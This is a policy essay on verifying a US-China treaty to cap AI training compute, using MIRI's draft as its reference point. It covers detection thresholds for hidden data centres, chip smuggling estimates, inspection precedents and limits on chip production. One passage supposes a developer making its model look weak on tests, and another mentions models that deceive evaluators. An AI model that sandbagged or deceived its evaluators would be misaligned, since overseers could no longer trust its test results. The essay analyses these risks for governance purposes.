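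The treaty's procedures are slow by comparison. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to answer it. An inspection could then take another day to begin, even if the Executive Council approved it at once. In those six days, 10,000 hidden chips could reach the ceiling five times, and 1,000 chips could get halfway there. A party could request an inspection without first asking for an explanation, but the 24 hours allowed for access is still most of the 28 hours that 10,000 chips need to reach the ceiling.

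To enforce the ceiling, the parties therefore have to find hidden chips before training starts. But they have more time to stop a frontier run. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 19 months for a run the size of Grok 4's, and a site that could finish it in two months would be hard to hide.

MIRI's low ceiling includes a margin of safety, so inspectors could miss a small violation and still stop a dangerous project in time, if a dangerous model takes far more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

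### How small a site can inspectors find?

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reached much the same conclusion as MIRI about which sites are detectable. They think sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Cooling probably explains the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre has far more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size, whereas a 1-megawatt site uses the same kind as hospitals and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt site has no distinctive features visible from outside.

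Smaller sites are also harder to pick out because there are so many candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Above 100 kilowatts there are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Twenty challenge inspections a year would make little difference to a search on that scale.

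The 10,000-chip boundary is approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis of public data, and four missed sites are a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they can combine satellite images with intercepted messages and informants. However, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues also expect that hidden, tightly secured sites would be hard to find with inspections and satellite images.

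Public searches show how much outsiders can find without a treaty. Epoch AI compiles a register of the largest AI data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the sites it has identified contain 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. That share is low partly because Epoch looks only for large sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Even after studying a site thoroughly, Epoch may not know which company is using the chips.

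The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that permits and company statements are not reliable enough by themselves. It recommends satellite images as an independent check and as one of several methods for verifying future agreements.

The owners of AI chips are easier to identify than the chips' locations. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six days,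 but to build one, a single owner would need to have acquired nearly all of the missing chips.

### Smuggled chips and the first count

The first count would be least certain in China, because smugglers have supplied a substantial part of its stock. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, based on two calculations. It first added up public allegations about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and unreported smuggling to reach about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of Chinese black-market sellers by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that bypass them, which gave about 700,000.

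The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch assumes that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of the chips diverted to China, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they detect most of the smuggling, the true total could be near the bottom of Epoch's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. A later ChinaTalk analysis put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not independent,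 because ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures and Epoch based its black-market calculation on the CNAS method.

The latest estimate is much higher. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis put the restricted Nvidia hardware that had reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis did not publish a number of chips, but Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 1.5 million Nvidia B200s or 2.1 million of the older H200s. Epoch's figures imply that a B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 1.5 million B200s would equal nearly 4 million H100s, more than twice the top of Epoch's range. Epoch's estimate does not include 2026 shipments, which may explain part of the gap. The number of chips would also be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and other equipment.

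Other evidence confirms that smuggling is substantial but does not establish its scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, studied six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

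The cases also show why a treaty would need inspectors who do not work for the seller and who do not accept sales records without checking them. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use them and to allow in-person inspections. But GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the companies often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell more, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of helping smugglers.

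For a treaty, the width of Epoch's range, 1.3 million H100-equivalents, matters more than its midpoint. If China declared 600,000 smuggled chips, American inspectors could not tell from sales records whether the count was complete or a million short.

However, the Chinese government could find and declare many smuggled chips if it wanted to, because selling them is legal inside China and public records show universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips. Some owners might hesitate to come forward if the register would expose their foreign suppliers to American prosecutors. MIRI's draft suggests buying chips from their owners or offering subsidised electricity to those who move them into monitored facilities.

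A count would also go out of date quickly, since new chips will soon make up most of the world's supply, and inspectors would have to track them from the factory. Scher and colleagues argue that the existing stock would still matter, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist rather than on their share of the total. If 100,000 chips are missing from the register, they can do the same training run whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million.

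### Who could cheat and who could leave

China can make AI chips that do not appear in any foreign company's sales records. If 1 per cent of Huawei's expected output for 2026, or 8,800 H100-equivalents, went to a secret site, the chips there could reach MIRI's ceiling in about 32 hours, though a run the size of Grok 4's would take almost two years. With 10 per cent, the Grok 4-sized run would take about two months. American inspectors would therefore need access to Huawei's production records or its factories.

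Chinese inspectors would have a similar problem in the United States. China would depend on records from TSMC in Taiwan and from American companies. Google uses many of its own chips in its own data centres, so those chips are not sold in the ordinary way. Because the American stock is much larger, the same percentage error would leave far more chips unaccounted for.

Epoch's national shares of 72 and 10 per cent would amount to 14.4 million and 2 million H100-equivalents if they apply to a world stock of 20 million. These figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but a Chinese government leaving the treaty could not count on those.

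| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate stock in H100-equivalents | 14.4 million | 2 million |
| Chips missing if the count is 1 per cent too low | 144,000 | 20,000 |
| Time for those missing chips to complete a run the size of Grok 4's | 6 weeks | 10 months |
| Time for the largest known site to complete the same run | 5 days | 10 weeks |

The last row, for SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger data centre, shows what could happen if a state left the treaty openly. The Chinese figure is probably too low because Huawei's chips are harder to train on. In either country, engineers would also need time to prepare the data and code, and would have less recent practice if the treaty had stopped large runs for years.

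A model dangerous enough to justify the treaty might take much more computation than Grok 4. If it took a hundred times as much, training it would take about six weeks with the whole American stock of AI chips and about ten months with the whole Chinese stock, assuming each country could connect its sites efficiently. The American breakout time would then be about one-seventh of the Chinese one.

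China therefore has more reason to fear an open American exit, while the United States has particular reason to worry about chips that China makes for itself. Better searches would reassure Washington but do little to lengthen American breakout time. MIRI's main answer to an open exit is to concentrate chips in declared facilities, where other parties can watch them more easily and disable them if necessary.

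Scher and colleagues also considered having the parties decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough for a forbidden run. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI models. The United States would also have the most to give up, since it has by far the larger stock of chips. The draft keeps the chips so that existing models can still run, but this leaves both countries with short breakout times, and the American one is shorter.

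### Would an incomplete count be good enough?

Optimists can point out that most AI chips are in a few very large data centres, which authorities could find within days, even if they took two years to find the smallest clusters. The supply chain is also narrow, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins, because hidden stocks can't grow afterwards. A secret project would also need experiments before its main training run, which would give other governments more time to notice it.

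Sceptics can reply that a small error in the count would leave enough chips for a violation. At the 8-bit speeds used above, eight clusters of 16 H100s could together reach MIRI's ceiling in about three months. Each cluster would be legal outside monitored facilities if its owner did not use it with the others. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 65,000 H100s in the same time, which is only a tenth of the number Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

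Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, makes this objection stronger. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with around 5,000 chips might be able to carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres. Thirteen such sites would have the 65,000 chips needed for the larger run, and each would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. MIRI's draft would ban some forms of distributed training, but a state already cheating might ignore the ban.

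Spreading a project out also gives inspectors more chances to find it. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of discovery each month and the project takes nine months, including preparation. A single site would have about a 9 per cent chance of discovery. With thirteen sites, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 1 − 0.99^117, or about 69 per cent. But this assumes that small sites are as easy to find as a large one and that the chances are independent. If one security service protected all thirteen equally well, the probability could be much lower.

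Because of these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also think production tracking would hold up better than searching for hidden sites if dangerous models came to need less computation. But production tracking cannot locate chips that left the factory before it began, so the parties would still have to rely on the first count for those chips.

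## Why would states not accept the same inspections?

The same inspections can harm one country much more than another. Inspectors who check whether a data centre obeys a treaty may also learn how the models there work, which military projects use the site and how to attack it. Countries differ in how much of this they need to hide, how much their rivals already know, and how well their own governments understand what AI companies are doing.

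Equal inspections could mean the same number of visits to each country or the same share of its data centres, and each government could call the rule that suits it reciprocal. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would cover less than 0.4 per cent of the 5,427 data centres in the United States, but more than 3.6 per cent of those in China, which has less than a tenth as many. Covering the same share in both countries would require at least ten times as many visits to American sites as to Chinese ones.

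### The transparency-security trade-off

Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, yet they rarely do. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring has to reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

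Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because it feared inspections would show its enemies how to attack the regime. That fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services, and American and British forces bombed the country in December 1998.

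Two states that value a treaty equally can still disagree about whether to accept the same inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state gains 100 by cheating undetected and loses 150 if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance of detection, a state expects to lose by cheating when 100(1 − p) is less than 150p, so p must be above 40 per cent to deter it. Suppose also that the treaty is worth 30 to each state, and that every ten percentage points of detection expose secrets worth 5 to country A and 10 to country B. Inspections good enough to deter cheating would then lose A about 20 and B about 40, so A signs and B refuses. If a better method halved what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is cheating, B's loss would fall to 20 and it would sign too.

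Scher and colleagues put verification at the centre of their draft because the parties don't trust each other, but that distrust also gives states more reason to fear their rivals' inspectors.

### How the missile treaties handled it

The United States and the Soviet Union found workable compromises in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The inspection rules were the same for both countries, although the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Once inspectors named a site, the host had nine hours to take them there.

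The treaty also protected the host. Inspectors could count and measure missiles, but the host's escorts took any photographs, using instant cameras so that each side got a copy. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment at the border and impound anything that could do more than the inspection required.

Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could therefore X-ray part of each canister that left the plant and, up to eight times a year, have one opened to look inside. In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the X-ray machine, the Soviets moved several missiles out without letting the Americans scan them.

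The United States first demanded a right to inspect anywhere at any time. When the Soviet Union became willing to accept very intrusive inspections in 1987, American military and intelligence officials had to consider giving Soviet inspectors the same access to American bases and defence contractors. The United States had its own secrets to protect, so it narrowed its proposal.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It also required both countries to share the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Its successor, New START, gave each side 18 inspections a year from 2011. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The host covered the warheads first, so inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. They could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared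 non-nuclear really was.

Equal inspection rights did not guarantee equal access. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes.

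### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

Measuring a missile doesn't teach an inspector enough to build one, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Inspectors also verified the missile treaties by counting objects, whereas inspectors of AI training have to find out what the chips are doing, which brings them closer to secret information.

Inspections would expose different secrets in the United States and China. Chinese inspectors who learned an American laboratory's training methods could help China get more out of its limited stock of chips. American inspectors would probably gain less from Chinese methods, since Chinese developers publish many of theirs. But they might learn how often Huawei's chips fail during training or how much foreign memory China still has in storage. The United States could then aim its export controls at the weakest points in China's chip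 supply.

If a treaty exempted military data centres, a government could hide a forbidden training run by classifying it. Without an exemption, a rival's inspectors would enter some of the country's most secret computing sites. A register of chip locations would also give an enemy a list of targets. That would be a greater danger to a country with its chips in a few large sites than to one with chips spread across many.

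Developers are cautious even with outsiders they choose. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised in September. Inspectors from a rival government would find that access much harder to get.

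Cryptography could reduce what inspectors learn. Lawfare describes techniques that could let a treaty agency write code that checks a developer's private training records against the FLOP limit and shows inspectors only a yes or no. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. However, a proof about declared records can't show that the operator declared everything.

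The techniques also work better for less sensitive computations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them already usable at a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, but highly sensitive ones would need serious investment in data-centre security and verification equipment. Frontier training, which a treaty would most need to verify, is close to the sensitive end, where the techniques are least mature.

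For now, switching chips off is the method that reveals least. David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong contributor who disclaims expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to reopen. This protects secrets but stops inference, and the United States would lose far more inference than China because it has about seven times as much AI computing power.

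### What each side can learn without inspections

A country needs fewer inspections if it can already see what its rival is doing. China can learn a great deal about American data centres from public sources. Large American companies report their capital spending to investors, local governments publish building permits, and journalists investigate projects that companies want to keep quiet. China discloses much less about its computing infrastructure. Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th for press freedom in 2025 and China 178th, out of 180 countries and territories. The United States would therefore learn more about its rival's data centres from identical inspections than China would, and China would be making the larger concession.

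Inspections focused on models would reveal more new information about American companies than about Chinese ones, because the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

The countries' intelligence services also differ. In the 1990s negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China objected to inspections based on national technical means (a state's own tools for checking others), partly because the United States had much better satellites and sensors. China also wanted a high threshold for approving inspections, and the final text requires 30 votes from the treaty's 51-member council. MIRI's draft relies on national technical means to catch a party that vetoes an inspection of itself. China might again object that the two countries would not benefit equally from the right to use them.

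Whistleblowers are another source of information that is unequal between countries. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes protections for them among four groups of verification mechanisms, because employees can confirm or contradict what their companies claim. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report serious dangers, and an American who suffers retaliation can go to an independent court. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret project could be prosecuted under a counter-espionage law that Beijing broadened in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security.

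The American advantage would shrink if the secret project belonged to the government, because the United States also prosecutes people who leak classified information. An employee of a classified laboratory would take a serious risk by talking to Chinese inspectors. MIRI's proposal to offer asylum addresses this problem in both countries, but a potential whistleblower would still have to leave the country with their family.

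### How well each government knows its own laboratories

A government can't accurately declare work that its companies conceal from it. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. In the White House accord on superintelligence, signed in September 2026, leading companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord doesn't require them to report those problems to a regulator.

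CAISSI, the renamed successor to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the main US federal testing agency and has a budget of $15 million a year. The UK's AISI has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model in 2025 and American developers released 59. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, CAISSI's annual budget would buy around 480 chips, too few to repeat even a small part of a frontier training run to test a company's account of it.

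U.S. states have filled part of the gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as an approach in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and public bodies have the power to check their claims. But a state agency's reports are a weak basis for an American declaration under a treaty, because California can't compel developers elsewhere to explain work its law doesn't cover.

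The Chinese government has more power over its companies. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has recently required behavioural controls, safety tests and ways of tracing models, and officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But several agencies share the work, and some lack the technical skill. Many of the experts work at research institutes that have no authority to demand a company's models or inspect its records. China has a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it faces substantial challenges at home.

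China's binding rules also have a gap that matters for a training treaty. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that companies' duties apply when they provide an AI service to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trained a model only for its own use, or for the state, could therefore fall outside the rules. China's newest safety framework covers models that deceive evaluators or improve themselves, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to stay inside a laboratory.

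Amodei's proposal would give evaluators that access. It is voluntary, so neither country currently requires an independent person to watch a frontier model during training. The American experiments are closer to what a treaty would need, but the Chinese state could more easily force a reluctant company to admit inspectors.

Regulators with the authority to enforce a treaty might still fail to enforce it honestly. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators that are independent enough from politics to stop training runs and revoke licences. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and the state, and local officials often gain from the growth of the companies that regulators supervise. A regulator under pressure might first accept an under-reported training run, then a test in which a developer had deliberately made its model look weak. After enough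 such exceptions, a laboratory could be violating the treaty without anyone in Beijing having decided to break it.

After China adopted a national clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent central inspection teams that bypassed local officials. China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent, because international inspectors already work there alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent of the Party. An AI treaty could copy that arrangement and require technical competence and outside access, which China can provide more easily than it can create an independent regulator.

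Central control would not help if Beijing itself decided to cheat. An American administration that sees AI leadership as a matter of national survival could also discourage its small testing agency from looking too closely at an American company. Reports from each country's regulators would be useful, but neither government has much reason to accept the other's without an independent check.

### Who can both sides trust to build the measuring device?

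Technical monitoring depends less on the honesty of officials, but it requires both sides to trust the equipment. Nuclear specialists distinguish between authentication, which means the inspectors are confident that a device reports the truth, and certification, which means the host is confident that it reveals nothing else and can't interfere with the site. Inspectors want to build and guard the device so that the host can't alter it, while the host wants the same control so that inspectors can't hide a microphone or transmitter inside.

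The conflict is unusually one-sided for chips, because many Chinese data centres run Nvidia chips and hardly any American data centres run Huawei chips. A reporting mechanism built into AI chips would therefore put American technology inside Chinese sites but almost no Chinese technology inside American ones. For Huawei's chips, however, American inspectors would have to trust reports from hardware designed and made in China.

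Beijing has already raised the issue with Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export controls, and told it to supply documents. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for chips that report their location, and that American experts had claimed Nvidia already had mature technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or "kill switches".

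The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. A bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report chips that appear to have been diverted. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location-checking software, which customers could choose to install.

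Location checks can be fairly harmless in themselves. A chip sends a signed reply to a server, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This reveals nothing about the chip's work and could help keep a treaty's register accurate. But American legislators want to use the technology to enforce controls against China. Beijing would find it hard to distinguish a chip that reports its location for a treaty from one that reports it for the Commerce Department, and a later software update could add other functions.

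Random selection can build some trust. Suppose the inspecting side delivers 20 monitoring devices, and the host picks ten at random to take apart and installs the rest. If one device contains a hidden transmitter, the host has a 50 per cent chance of picking it. If five devices contain transmitters, the chance that all five go undetected is only 1.6 per cent. If the host finds none, it can be fairly sure that the inspectors have not altered many of the devices.

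The calculation assumes that the host would recognise the alteration. That is plausible for a simple sensor, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and nobody can check them all by taking the chip apart. It is therefore easier to certify separate power sensors, or a small processor beside each chip, than a mechanism inside the chip. If both countries jointly designed the sensor or processor and each could inspect its production, neither would have to rely on the other's chip industry.

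### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint American, Chinese and British paper on these problems. Its twelve authors include Wang Dong of Peking University, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn governance goals into claims concrete enough to check. For example, inspectors can test a statement that no run at a site exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly.

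Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other people's proposals suggest that these could burden the two countries unequally. Oversight by people with access to code and staff could begin soonest, but it would expose the leader's methods. Cryptographic proofs would expose the least but are the hardest to apply to large training runs. Monitoring through chips, networks and data-centre equipment would favour the country that made the hardware, currently mostly the United States. A treaty that combined human oversight with American-designed monitors would therefore require a concession from each side, and might be easier to negotiate than one that relied on either alone.

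Shih and colleagues write that the verification mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. They also consider how to develop verification tools that both sides trust. Developing the tools jointly would address distrust of the measuring device more directly than asking one country to approve a device the other had already built.

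Cold War rivals once agreed to allow different methods of verifying limits on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons but could not agree on how to measure them. Washington preferred a cable buried near the explosion, which the shock wave crushed at a measurable speed, while Moscow preferred seismic readings from a distance. They tried both in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite as a precedent in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Soviet scientists helped measure an explosion in Nevada that August, and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan a month later. The two governments then agreed on rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect in 1990, sixteen years after they signed it.

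Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, wants similar technical work on AI to start before a treaty looks likely. His *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts. American companies may support at least the research. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government in July 2026 to back tools for pacing AI development.

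China has much less experience of arms control with the United States than the Soviet Union had. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* points out that China has barely any agreements with Washington on reducing nuclear risks and has traditionally opposed nuclear agreements with the United States. China voluntarily warned the United States and other countries before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but it rejected calls for a binding promise to do so. Advance notice of large training runs would be a comparable disclosure, and Beijing could give it without admitting inspectors.

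## Should the treaty also limit the making of chips?

If a treaty limits only training, chip factories keep adding to the computing power each country could use if it cheated or withdrew. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply about 63,000 H100-equivalents a day in 2026. At the 8-bit speeds used earlier, one day's output could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three months. Huawei takes almost four weeks to produce as much computing power as Nvidia does in a day.

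Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production and only two would cap it. The two are MIRI's draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a cap as part of a "pause button" that also uses export controls, licences and FLOP limits built into chips.

### Five ways to treat the factories

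The least demanding option is to track chips without limiting how many are made. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and companies could make as many as they could sell. Inspectors would have few places to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could make frontier chips in a secret factory today, because such a factory would be too large and complex to hide. They expect secret factories to become more feasible if dangerous models need less computation in future.

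Tracking chips does not slow the growth of stocks, and American stocks are growing faster than China's. If 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output went to the United States and all of Huawei's stayed in China, that year's production would raise the American advantage in chips from about 7 to 1 to about 11 to 1. This estimate ignores foreign chips that reach China, but the advantage would clearly still grow. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, they would provide only about 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

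A cap on chip production could keep the total number of chips constant. If chips last five years, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May 2026 would take four million a year. That is about a sixth of what Nvidia alone will make in 2026, so even a cap that allowed full replacement would drastically shrink the industry. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests factory inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips, or to check that a factory makes only authorised designs.

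A cap on chip production would have to count computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch forecasts that the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 will have the computing power of nearly four H100s, and the average Huawei chip about 0.6. If the treaty counted chips, equal quotas would allow American designs more than six times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

If AI chip production halted completely, stocks would shrink as chips wore out, and breakout times would slowly lengthen. A halt would stop the American lead in chips from growing, but it would also stop Huawei before it had built an independent supply. Scher and colleagues treat a halt as the fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Factories that make AI chips also make other kinds, so inspectors would still have to check that they made only the other kinds.

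Destroying existing chips would achieve little if the factories kept running. Nvidia could replace the world's May 2026 stock in less than a year, while Huawei would need more than two years to replace China's. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding would take a decade or more, but that would hold only if the parties closed the factories too.

| Option | Breakout time | Economic cost | Effect on the follower |
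|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor production only | Shortens as stocks grow | Low | Falls further behind in chips while American companies make far more |
| Cap total output | Roughly constant if the cap allows only replacement | High for chipmakers and for growing AI services | Depends on who gets the permitted chips |
| Assign national shares | Depends on each country's share | As for a cap, and higher if quotas favour less efficient factories | Can preserve, narrow or widen the gap |
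| Halt production | Lengthens slowly; shortens again if factories restart | Very high, and rising as chips wear out | Stays about 7 to 1 behind and can't develop its own industry |
| Destroy existing chips | Perhaps a decade or more, but only if factories close too | Highest, since existing AI services stop | Loses fewer chips, but rebuilds more slowly if factories stay open |

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

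MIRI's draft combines tracking with an optional cap. Under the first paragraph of Article VI, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) coordinates the monitoring of AI chip factories and key production inputs, such as EUV machines. Monitoring begins when a factory fabricates the logic die or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the finished chip is in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues leave the exact list of factories and hardware to an annex.

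Under the second paragraph, factories that inspectors can't track must stop making AI chips until the CTB declares that monitoring is good enough. This gives the host country a strong reason to cooperate. However, the United States and China can each veto the CTB's decisions, so read literally, either country could block the other's factories from making AI chips by vetoing that declaration. If a factory closes or switches to other products, monitoring ends once the CTB has overseen the change.

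The fourth paragraph bars anyone in a member country from selling AI chips or the equipment for making them unless the CTB authorises and tracks the transfer. The CTB presumes approval for chip sales to buyers in member countries. Equipment sales get no such presumption, and each one needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which considers whether the receiving country might divert the machines or leave the treaty. The CTB presumes refusal for sales of either chips or equipment to non-parties.

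Other advanced chips, made with a 28-nanometre process or better, move freely between member countries, as does the equipment for making them. Sales to non-parties need authorisation. AI equipment is hard to separate from other chipmaking equipment because the same lithography machine can print processors for phones and for data centres. If the annex classed every such machine as AI equipment, most of the advanced chip industry would need the Council's permission to expand. If it classed machines by their declared use, a factory could buy one for phone chips and later switch to data-centre chips, and inspectors would have to detect the change.

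The Executive Council may limit total annual production of AI chips, to stop countries building up capacity for a breakout. The limit should allow replacement of ageing chips and a modest expansion for approved uses. But the Council decides by consensus, so there is no limit until the United States and China both agree to one. A deadlock leaves production unlimited, which favours the country that is adding chips faster.

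### Why the draft treats machines more strictly than chips

Scher and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply new chips for much longer. They particularly worry that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry with other members' help and then withdraw. The draft would require a departing country to hand over or disable its clusters and chip-making equipment, but a government that had decided to build superintelligence might refuse.

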